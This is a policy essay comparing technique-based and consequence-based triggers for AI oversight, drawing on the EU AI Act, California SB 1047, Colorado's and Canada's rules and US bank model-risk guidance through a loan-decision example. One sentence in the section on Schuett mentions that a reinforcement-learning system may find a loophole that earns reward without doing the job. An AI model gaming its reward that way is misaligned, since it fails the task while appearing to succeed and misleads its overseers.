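# Should AI oversight be triggered by technique or by consequences?

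## What a trigger for oversight is

Banks, schools and public agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who do. Some of that software falls under an oversight regime, a set of rules under which somebody checks a system before an organisation relies on it, and usually keeps checking afterwards. The checker may be a public regulator or a risk department inside the organisation. Nobody can review every formula in use, so each regime needs a trigger, a test for which systems to review.

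The rest of a regime consists of the duties that apply once a system meets the test. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, had both a trigger and duties for the most powerful AI models. In the bill's final version, the trigger mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The duties were to write a safety plan and to take reasonable care against disasters, meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize the bill's trigger but mostly not its duties, since the same trigger could be paired with strict or lenient duties.

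Separating the trigger from the duties it imposes helps when people complain of too much or too little regulation. A regime with a wide trigger and light duties, such as putting the tool on a list and naming someone responsible for it, can easily cost less than one with a narrow trigger that requires a year of testing.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates what a law covers from whom it covers, where it applies and from what date. The dispute between technique and consequences is about what a law covers. Some regimes define their scope largely by whom they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, would apply the rules for frontier AI, the most advanced systems, to any company that spends enough on AI research, whatever its individual models are like.

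### Technique, consequence, or both

A technique trigger depends on how a system works or how it was built. Examples are whether the system is AI and whether it learned from data. For the largest AI models, the most common version is a compute threshold, which is a set number of training operations. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25, as the think tank Third Way notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

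A consequence trigger depends on what people use a system for and what harm its errors could do. The rule "Review any tool that decides whether a person gets credit" is a pure example, because it would apply to both a neural network and a printed table.

A combined trigger uses both tests. The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, lists high-risk uses. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives employment, law enforcement and judicial administration as examples, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) adds credit scoring. But the list covers only AI systems, so a tool must meet tests of both technique and use before the heavy duties apply.

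A trigger that requires both tests covers fewer systems than either test alone, and a trigger that either test can set off covers more. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts how Senate Bill 1047 moved from the second kind to the first within months. In May 2024 the bill covered a model that passed the compute line *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that did. The final text dropped the performance test and covered a model that passed the compute line *and* cost enough to train. The earlier wording reduced the risk of missing cheap but capable models, while the later wording reduced the risk of covering ordinary models once computing became cheap.

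Some tests don't fit neatly into either type. Schuett treats capabilities, meaning what a system can do, as a separate category from technique and application. For example, the ability to make a decision without human involvement is a property of the software, but lawmakers care about it because of its possible consequences.

### One loan decision, four tools

Suppose a bank lends to consumers without requiring collateral and has to approve or reject each applicant. It could use any of four tools to decide.

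The simplest is a spreadsheet. It subtracts rent and existing debt payments from monthly income, and rejects any applicant whose new repayment would exceed a fixed share of what remains. A manager chose that share, and nothing in the spreadsheet was learned from data.

The second tool is a scorecard that a statistician fits by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. She uses past loans with known outcomes to estimate a weight for each fact about the borrower, such as income or missed payments. For a new applicant, the scorecard multiplies each fact by its weight, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The bank refuses applicants whose p is above a cut-off.

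A machine-learning model could learn from the same loan records with fewer restrictions on the form of the rule it learns. It might consist of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Such a model can pick up combinations of facts that no one thought to specify, and it can't be read as a short list of weights.

The last system is an agent built on a language model. The model generates text, and the software around it lets it open documents and carry out steps. The agent reads the applicant's payslips, bank statements and letter, then recommends a decision to a loan officer.

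The applicants are the same people in all four cases, and the loans are the same size. Someone wrongly refused goes without the money or borrows elsewhere on worse terms. Someone wrongly approved may fall into debt, and the bank takes a loss. So the stakes, meaning the harm an error does, are the same for all four tools, though the likelihood of an error and the chance that anybody notices one may well differ. A pure technique trigger can treat the four tools differently, while a pure consequence trigger has to treat them alike. Much of the disagreement is over whether having to treat them alike is a merit or a defect.

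### Why every trigger is a stand-in

A lending regulator wants to prevent people from being wrongly refused loans or ruined by debt, but it must decide which tools to examine before those harms occur. The trigger therefore has to be something visible in advance that the regulator hopes correlates with them.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that every rule is a generalisation that stands in for some background justification. The justification for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive. The rule sets the age at sixteen, although some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds drive badly. It is a rule, and more than a rule of thumb, because officials follow it even in the cases where it misfires. Schauer calls such a generalisation "entrenched". If a trigger is entrenched and the bank's spreadsheet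 falls outside it, the bank owes no review under that regime, even if everyone involved agrees that the spreadsheet is dangerous.

Schauer's alternative is to let the official judge each case on its merits, as when a police officer is told to ensure safe driving but has no speed limit to enforce. Software oversight could work this way in principle, but judging how dangerous a tool is takes much of the work of reviewing it, and the purpose of a trigger is to determine which tools to review.

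Technique triggers and consequence triggers are both proxies, though this is easier to miss with consequence triggers. *Legal Considerations* observes that compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Among consequence triggers, a list of high-risk uses that includes "credit scoring" generalises about credit tools, many of which will never hurt anybody, and an estimate of how much harm a tool could do is a forecast that may be wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the law uses proxies all the time and that this is no objection in itself. The objection to a trigger has to be that it is a bad proxy, which it can be in four main ways.

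### Four ways a trigger can fail

A trigger is over-inclusive when it catches systems that need no review. Schauer's example is a "No dogs allowed" sign that keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI to include logic-based methods as well as machine learning. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this definition would cover nearly all existing and future software.

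Under-inclusive triggers miss systems that need review. In 2020, UK regulators replaced cancelled school exams with grades from an algorithm that used decades-old statistical methods. O'Shaughnessy (2022) describes in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* how its results raised the concerns about bias that people usually associate with complex AI. A trigger written for modern machine learning would have missed it. A single trigger can be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by Senate Bill 1047. They also expect a fixed compute threshold to catch more and more unremarkable models as the frontier advances.

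Some triggers take too much work to apply. New York City set up a task force in 2017 to address the city's use of automated decision systems. One city agency argued that the working definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen-month term, O'Shaughnessy reports, the task force had narrowed its goal to deciding which systems oversight should cover. Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. To count training compute, somebody has to decide whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. Consequence triggers also take work, because somebody has to estimate the harm. When it remains unclear whether a rule applies, *Legal Considerations* notes, some firms comply with rules that never applied to them and others break rules without meaning to.

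Finally, a trigger may fail because it is easy to evade. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to count compute in whatever way keeps a model just under the threshold. Companies can also evade a trigger by changing a system's label. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes AI systems that a company classifies as research and development while they do operational work inside the firm. In the loan example, the bank could copy its scorecard into a spreadsheet as a table of points and say that it no longer uses a statistical model. If a regulator asked about consequences, the bank could say that the score only "informs" the loan officer, even if the officer follows it every time.

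Fixing one flaw in a trigger tends to worsen another. Schuett asks that a legal definition be neither over- nor under-inclusive, that people can understand it and apply it precisely with little effort, and that it survive technical change. A bright line such as 10^26 operations is precise but copes badly with technical change. "Any tool with a significant effect on people" will probably remain applicable through several generations of technology, but lawyers could keep disputing what "significant" means throughout that time.

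### Oversight before use and liability after harm

A trigger is part of oversight that acts before anyone is harmed. Liability applies afterward, when someone who has been harmed sues and a court decides whether the defendant broke the law. The court need not decide what counts as AI, since, as O'Shaughnessy points out, liability rules aimed directly at a harm can work without a precise definition of the technology.

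Laws on negligence and discrimination are of this kind. A lender that owes a customer reasonable care owes it whether the careless step was mistyping a spreadsheet cell or training a neural network badly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US statute against discrimination in lending, applies to the bank in all four versions of the loan example.

How much the Act forbids is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Act, removed the "effects test" for lending policies that look neutral but fall harder on one group on 22 April 2026, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page. The agency replaced the test with a statement that the Act does not authorise liability on that ground, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*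 (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the change to matter most for loans not secured by real estate, which include those in the example, and adds that state laws are unchanged. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued in October to overturn the rule. The outcome will apply equally to the spreadsheet and the agent.

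If liability already covers every technique, why review anything in advance? In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell gives the standard answer, that the choice depends on whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm it does, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. In the loan example, the bank knows its tools better than any regulator does and can afford to pay damages, which favours liability. But a refused applicant seldom learns that a formula was wrong, and her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, which favours review in advance. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) later found that using both is generally better than relying on one.

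### Terms from bank supervision

US bank supervisors issued general guidance on models in April 2011, and its terms recur throughout the debate. They replaced it on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, announced in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2011 text is often more detailed.

In this setting, a *model* is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. The wording differs by regulator and by year, and the current US text excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, generative AI and agentic AI.

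*Model risk* is the potential for harm from decisions that rest on wrong or misused model output. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its version of the 2011 text, traces this risk to errors in the model and to the use of sound models for purposes they do not fit. For example, a scorecard fitted to salaried employees could be accurate for them but mislead a bank that uses it to assess the self-employed.

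*Validation* is an independent check that a model is sound and performs as intended. Under the older guidance, validators should generally have had no part in building the model and no stake in whether it is found valid. They examine the design, monitor the model in use, and compare its output with what happened. For the scorecard, this comparison is between predicted and actual defaults.

A *model inventory* is an organisation's record of its models. The FDIC text suggests recording each model's purpose, inputs and any restrictions on use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. It also suggests including models still under development and those recently retired.

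*Materiality* is how much depends on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases it on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, and purpose, meaning how important the model's job is. Banks use materiality for *tiering*, which is sorting models into risk classes that determine how closely each one is reviewed. An immaterial model may need little more than an entry in the records and monitoring to see whether its role grows.

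Materiality is thus a test of consequences, but this guidance applies it only to tools that already count as models. A spreadsheet outside the definition gets no tier, however many loans the bank uses it to decide. The Federal Reserve does say that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. It also says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, so the document places no binding duty on the bank even for tools that meet the definition.

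## The case for triggering oversight by technique

Supporters of technique triggers point out that a technical test relies on a fact the developer already has, in the code or the training records, while a consequence test requires a forecast. When a bank buys a tool for deciding on loans, for example, it can find out whether the tool learned its rule from past data, but it can't yet know how many people the tool will wrongly refuse.

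A developer needs to know whether a law covers its product before selling it, and often before knowing who will buy it. If the test is whether the product contains a neural network, the developer and the regulator should reach the same answer without arguing about harm. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wayne Law Review, 2025), the legal scholar Paul Weitzel criticizes most legal definitions of AI but grants that those naming a particular architecture are easier to understand and give clearer rules. Compute thresholds are appealing for the same reason.

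Even so, someone has to decide what counts as part of the tool. None of the policies Weitzel reviewed defines "system". He imagines a hiring app that relies on a weather app to estimate how many outdoor workers to take on. Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so if the two apps form one system, the maker of the weather app may have duties because of a hiring product it doesn't know about. This weakens the claim that technique is easy to check, though a consequence trigger also requires deciding what the tool includes.

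### Hazards that come with the technique

A more ambitious argument is that some ways of building software create hazards, whatever the software is for. The best known of these hazards is opacity. Anyone can read the bank's spreadsheet in a few minutes and say what it will do with any applicant, including kinds of applicant the bank has never had. Several hundred decision trees are too many to read that way, so a reviewer has to run test cases and hope that they resemble future applicants. Thousands of test cases may miss a fault that affects only people with two part-time jobs and no credit card.

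Learning from data adds a different problem. Mistakes in the spreadsheet come from what a person typed, but the tree model can go wrong even when its code is correct, for example because the loan records included few self-employed borrowers or reflected an earlier loan officer's prejudices. The reviewer therefore has to examine the data as well as the program. If the model keeps learning in use, the review may also stop being accurate as the model changes. Weitzel thinks most legal definitions are wrong not to separate systems that finish learning before release from those that continue afterward.

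German banks and insurers have used these hazards to define AI. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper for about 2,500 financial companies, counts a system as AI when something adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable shapes its decisions. The Committee excludes ordinary regression because people choose the variables, anyone can see the effect of each one, and the same application always gets the same score. It adds that logistic regression is much less likely than a neural network to behave unexpectedly. It cites research on how easily people can interpret the two, but gives no failure rates for either.

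Even the German Banking Industry Committee doesn't decide whether a system is AI by the name of its method alone. It accepts that when a regression is the last step in a chain of software that keeps retraining itself and generating new variables, the whole chain may count as AI.

The bank's scorecard is readable, but its weights come from the same loan records as the tree model, so it can pick up any prejudice in those records too. The bank can find that prejudice more easily in the scorecard. A trigger aimed at opacity should therefore exclude the scorecard, while one aimed at learned behaviour should include it.

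Weitzel also worries that a function called softmax could make a prediction of reoffending look far more certain to a parole board than the evidence allows. Many machine-learning systems use softmax to convert internal scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two possible outcomes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives the leading outcome a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. But in the two-outcome case, softmax is the same formula as the simple scorecard's p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the gap, so if softmax causes overconfidence, the scorecard's formula does too.

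### Scarce reviewers and existing controls

Few people can examine training data or probe a neural network for hidden faults, and checking spreadsheets would leave them less time for systems that are harder to check. The German Banking Industry Committee warns that a broad definition of AI would send supervisors to applications with no specific AI risk and draw them away from the systems that matter. Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, similarly argued that the AI Act's broad definition penalised technologies that pose no new risk, and that the Act should cover only approaches to AI that create significant challenges.

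This argument assumes that systems built with other techniques are already overseen. For regression models in banking, the Committee can point to substantial controls. Banks validate their models independently, document their assumptions, track each version and keep records that let an auditor trace a decision. The Committee expects the AI Act to duplicate this work without necessarily adding any protection. It speaks for the companies that would pay for the duplication, but banks do have these controls in place.

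They are also specific to banking. An employer that ranks job applicants with a regression may have none of them, but a trigger that exempts regression exempts the employer as well as the bank.

### From a list of techniques to one verb

The EU first tried to define AI by listing techniques. Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* reproduces the annex to the 2021 draft, which listed three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, together with Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The bank's scorecard clearly fell under this definition.

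Oxford Law Blogs complained that the list would classify even calculators as AI, and suggested dropping the term "AI" and adopting a "Technology Regulation" with graded risks. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) scored proposed definitions from the US, the UK, the EU and Brazil against seven premises, including that a definition should be technically unambiguous, cover all AI and exclude everything else. None of the definitions passed. The 2021 EU text covered all of optimisation, although much of that field is mathematics unrelated to AI.

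The final Act dropped the annex, and its Article 3(1) defines an AI system by what it does. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements. The table applies each element to the bank's spreadsheet.

| Element of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | Does the spreadsheet meet it? |
|---|---|---|
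| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software that computes, even a quantum or biological computer | Yes |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control; only fully manual systems fail | Probably: staff enter figures and the sheet returns a result |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Learning during use, which "may" makes optional | It doesn't have to |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer encoded, or that one can deduce from the system's behaviour | Yes |
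| "infers" how to generate outputs | An AI technique went into building the system | No: a manager wrote the rule |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad categories of output | Yes |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An active effect on surroundings, including digital ones | Yes |

Six of the elements exclude very little, so whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". The European Commission calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition". In everyday computing, inference can mean just producing an output from an input, as a calculator does. The Commission reads the Act's phrase more broadly, to include how developers built the system, so the main question is where the system's rules came from. In machine learning, the system derives them from data. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, experts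 write down facts and rules, and an inference engine combines them to reach conclusions about new cases, but software that only carries out rules "defined solely by natural persons" is not AI.

The second group of techniques makes that last boundary hard to draw. The European Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though their knowledge came from doctors. The German Banking Industry Committee excludes health insurers' classical expert systems from the definition because they apply predefined rules and always give the same result.

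### Which simple systems the EU leaves out

The European Commission describes several groups of software that fall outside the definition. One is basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet or a database query for last month's customers. The Commission also excludes software that only describes data, such as a sales dashboard, and chess programs that search through moves and score positions with a formula their programmers wrote. It excludes very simple predictors even though they use past data, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. It also exempts some uses of machine learning that only speed up established calculations, for instance in weather simulation.

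The bank's scorecard is hard to classify. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning from labelled examples how to map inputs to outputs, which is what a statistician does when fitting weights to loans with known outcomes. But the Commission exempts systems used to accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, this exempts software that speeds up or imitates regression, but leaves unclear whether regression itself is exempt. The German Banking Industry Committee reads it as exempting regression too.

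The European Commission's reason for the exemption supports the Committee. The Commission says that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", but four paragraphs later it describes basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. A fitted scorecard does not meet that description, because its weights were learned.

Two of the Commission's tests for simplicity depend on a method's history or a system's performance rather than on technique. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a method is basic. It also exempts any system whose performance a basic statistical learning rule could achieve, even if the system uses machine learning. To apply this second test, a developer has to compare the system with a simpler one, which loses some of the ease of checking that made a technical test attractive.

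Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties for those uses begin in December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A bank that introduces the tree model after that date will have to meet them, but a bank that introduces the scorecard for the same applicants and loans will not if regression is exempt.

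*Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee saw signs that the AI Office, the Commission's body for the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Bulgarian courts have already sent it questions about fairly ordinary software. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes a customer with unpaid bills who argued that a telecoms company's automatic fee calculation fell under the Act. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) summarises another referral,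 about software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. The definition is quick to apply to a neural network or a plain spreadsheet, but not to much of the software between them.

### A survey of 100 definitions

Other governments have had at least as much trouble defining AI. Weitzel collected 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, which he found through news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and searches by country. He sorted every word of every definition into themes by hand. Thirty-two documents did not define AI. Fifty-four mentioned autonomy or decision-making, 46 mentioned learning or adapting, and 31 mentioned inference or reasoning. Only 17 named specific methods, such as neural networks or statistical modelling.

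His best-known finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI. He thinks the problem is that words like "infer" set no minimum level of complexity. Even a sundial or a chart that converts cups to litres derives new information from old. He doesn't think the EU avoids this problem by requiring more than "basic data processing", because Alan Turing showed that a machine with a few simple operations can carry out any computation, including a large language model's.

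The argument from Turing proves less than Weitzel claims. A language model does consist of simple steps, but unlike the conversion chart, it was trained on data. The figure of a quarter also warrants some caution. Weitzel did the coding alone, and he says the collection is not comprehensive. He meant to include only policies that governments had adopted, but his appendix contains Canadian and Brazilian bills and a Kenyan draft. The footnote to the figure leads to counts of the elements but no list of the jurisdictions that failed the calculator test, so readers can't check his verdicts individually.

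The survey shows that many governments chose definitions that barely distinguish one system from another. This counts against vague definitions more than against triggering oversight by technique. For laws aimed at the most powerful models, Weitzel would replace "inference" with machine learning, accepting that this leaves out systems built on logic or expert rules. He still doubts that any single definition can work across all fields, and concludes that regulating AI directly is unlikely to succeed.

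### Do technical definitions go out of date?

A legal definition that names a method can fail to cover the methods that replace it. Weitzel gives the example of a law on abusive images that defines AI as generative adversarial networks, a common way to generate images in 2018. By 2024 most image generators used diffusion models, which learn to restore degraded pictures, so the law would not have covered them. *LLMs meet the AI Act* explores how the EU could avoid amending its Act each time the technology changes.

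One way to keep a technique trigger from going out of date is to define it by what the methods have in common. Both kinds of image generator learn from data, so the word "infers" in the AI Act's definition covers both. Another is to leave the law alone and revise the guidance. The European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* describes the guidelines as "designed to evolve over time". Specific rules can also help a law to last. Ojanen (2025) argues in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* that the AI Act would have been badly outdated without the provisions that legislators added for general-purpose models. Consequence triggers need updating too, and the Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year.

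These replies answer the objection, but they weaken the main attraction of a technical definition, which was certainty. The more easily the definition can change to keep up, the less certainty it provides. The German Banking Industry Committee complains that companies can't rely on guidance that evolves. Its members based investment and compliance plans on the February 2025 version, which the Commission formally adopted that July.

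### Is complexity a guide to harm?

The other objection is that a regulator can learn little from a method's complexity about how much damage a tool can do. Weitzel contrasts Netflix's recommendations with a system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Both can use machine learning, but a bad prediction can keep someone in prison for years, while a bad film recommendation wastes an evening.

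Supporters of technique triggers can concede that technique doesn't indicate how much damage an error would do. But the expected harm from a tool also depends on how often it errs and how likely people are to miss the errors. Technique bears on both, particularly on whether people will notice. The EU Act uses a second test, its list of uses, to account for the damage. The film recommender and the reoffending predictor both pass the technique test, but the list of uses separates them. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

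That reply doesn't help when a simple tool is put to a serious use. If a parole board relied on a printed table of points, the table would fail the first test, so nobody would apply the second. Excluding the table makes sense only if people generally catch the errors of simple tools. A table or a spreadsheet is easier to check than a neural network, but a technique trigger doesn't require anyone to check it.

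## The case for triggering oversight by consequences

Supporters of consequence triggers argue that bad decisions harm people, and that the method behind a decision matters only because it makes a bad one more or less likely. The stakes in the loan example are the same for all four tools, so these supporters would have the bank examine all four.

The slogan for triggering oversight by consequences is that equal stakes deserve equal scrutiny. On a modest reading, it means only that tools with equal stakes should all be subject to oversight. A reviewer could then spend an afternoon on a spreadsheet and three months on a tree model. Requiring the same review for every tool is hard to defend, because some tools take far less effort to check.

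The modest version is also a reply to the claim that simple tools are safe enough to go without review. Part of the purpose of a review is to find out whether a given spreadsheet is safe. The manager who built it may have subtracted rent twice, and software that applies fixed rules has done serious harm.

Supporters also argue that rules about effects last longer than rules about techniques. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, applies to a lender's language-model agent. If the Act had named the scoring methods of its time, Congress would have had to rewrite it several times by now.

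### Technology neutrality

The general principle, which lawyers call technology neutrality, is that a rule should apply in the same way whatever technology people use. It became prominent in the 1990s, when governments were writing rules for online commerce and didn't want to commit to one kind of electronic signature or payment. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton administration called for rules that neither require nor assume a particular technology. In 2002 the EU told its national telecoms regulators to aim for rules that neither impose nor favour one type of technology. The EU's 2016 data protection regulation gives a further reason for neutrality, which is that if protection depended on the technique used, companies could escape it by changing technique.

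A technology-neutral rule can still burden some technologies more than others. A duty to explain each refusal is easy to meet with a spreadsheet and hard with a tree model. Supporters accept this because the extra burden comes from the tree model being harder to explain, not from the rule singling it out.

UK financial firms mostly favour technology-neutral rules. In October 2022 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked whether their rulebooks should define AI. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises the 54 responses. Most respondents thought that a definition for the financial sector would not help. They said it could soon be out of date, be too broad or too narrow, and conflict with the regulators' own technology-neutral approach. They also warned that firms could arrange their affairs to fall outside it (regulatory arbitrage). Most preferred principles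 focused on outcomes for consumers and markets, with firms answerable for good outcomes whether or not they used AI.

These views come from companies the rules would bind. Industry bodies sent almost a quarter of the responses and banks another fifth. Respondents also said that existing governance rules were sufficient for AI, and a company that wants no new AI rules has a reason to oppose a definition that such rules could use. The warning about arbitrage is more persuasive because the respondents were predicting the behaviour of firms like themselves.

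A minority disagreed. Some supporters of a definition thought it would prevent firms from applying the rules inconsistently. Others said the answer depended on what the regulators did next, because if there were rules specific to AI, firms would need to know what counted as AI. That seems right, and it limits the argument for neutrality, because a regulator can do without a definition of AI only if it imposes no duties specific to AI.

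### Schuett's argument for naming the risk

Schuett reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a legal definition requires. He bases several of his requirements on general legal principles, such as the EU's rules on proportionality and legal certainty and the US doctrine that strikes down vague statutes. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements. Many define AI by comparison with human intelligence, a disputed concept. Others require a system to achieve its goals. Read literally, that excludes a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, even though such a car is among the systems that most need review.

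Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most of the vague words that courts already interpret in statutes. Leaving the definition to judges would only change who has to solve the problem. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) found another difficulty in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, which surveyed experts and reviewed policy documents. Researchers preferred definitions based on what systems technically do, while policy-makers tended to compare systems with human thinking and behaviour. Definitions based on that comparison fit hypothetical future machines better than the software already in use.

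Schuett advises legislators to leave the term "AI" out of a law's scope and name the risks they want to reduce. He quotes the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who say that lawmakers need rules against unsafe driving but don't need to decide whether a partly self-driving car is a robot.

Schuett offers three ways to name a risk: by how a system is made, by what it is used for and by what it can do. He includes the first because some methods bring their own hazards. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system by rewarding it, and the system may find a loophole that earns the reward without doing the job. He thinks that only definitions by use avoid catching harmless systems, and that none of the three reliably catches every dangerous one. He would combine them, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

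So Schuett opposes defining AI but does not advocate triggering oversight by consequences alone. He criticised the EU's 2021 draft for treating all its listed techniques alike, arguing that a recruiting system built on simple statistics poses less risk than one built on supervised learning. He gives no evidence for this, and the two categories overlap. A recruiting system built on regression uses both simple statistics and supervised learning, and like the bank's scorecard, it could pick up prejudice from past records.

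### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's federal government applies this kind of oversight to its own departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system can be in scope if it makes or supports administrative decisions, which are, in short, decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies only to automated systems, but its definition of them is broad and includes rule-based systems and regression as well as neural networks.

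Before putting a system into operation, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the 2024 version as a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the department's duties. According to the law firm Osler, these may include review by qualified experts, human involvement in the decisions, backup plans, and approval by the department's top official or by the Treasury Board.

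The score depends on the algorithm, the system's design, its data, the type of decision and the impact. Technique therefore affects how much scrutiny a system gets, but not whether it gets any. If a Canadian department used the four lending tools to decide on student loans, all four would need an assessment. The tree model would probably score higher than the spreadsheet because it is harder to read. This approach is close to the modest version of equal scrutiny.

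### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado planned to apply similar ideas to private companies. Its 2024 AI act required companies that used "high-risk" AI systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but it will never take effect. Critics objected to the act's breadth and to uncertainty about how to comply, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). In December 2025 President Trump singled out the act in an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original was due to take effect.

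As of early December 2026, the replacement is law but not yet in force. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

The new trigger drops the term "AI". Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a tool must pass several tests before the duties apply:

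- It processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
- The decision concerns education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services.
- The output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

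The tree model and the language-model agent in the loan example would pass all of these, and so would the scorecard if it ran as ordinary software. It is less clear whether the spreadsheet would. The act excludes calculators outright, but it excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning or large language models. If staff only type in an applicant's figures and read off a refusal, a lawyer could argue that the spreadsheet requires no human analysis and so stays in scope. If the bank put its scorecard into a spreadsheet, the answer might also depend on whether logistic regression is machine learning, a term the act doesn't define. Colorado removed AI from the trigger, but its spreadsheet exemption brings back part of the EU's problem.

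The duties are fairly light. The bank must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. A bank can rely on the notice it already sends under federal credit law if that notice also meets the state's requirements. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

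The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) bases its case for the bill on effects, arguing that people who lose a job, a home or their health care through automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes. By that reasoning, it's odd that the act gives no rights to an applicant whom a loan officer refuses on a hunch. But any regime for software has to distinguish software's decisions from human ones, so even a consequence trigger depends slightly on technique.

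### Harm is hard to predict

Colorado's trigger depends on the kind of decision a tool is used for, so it mostly avoids the common objection to consequence triggers that nobody knows in advance what harm a tool will do. The bank knows that it uses its tree model to decide on loans, even if it can't forecast the model's errors. Canada asks for a forecast, but only to set the impact level of a system already in scope.

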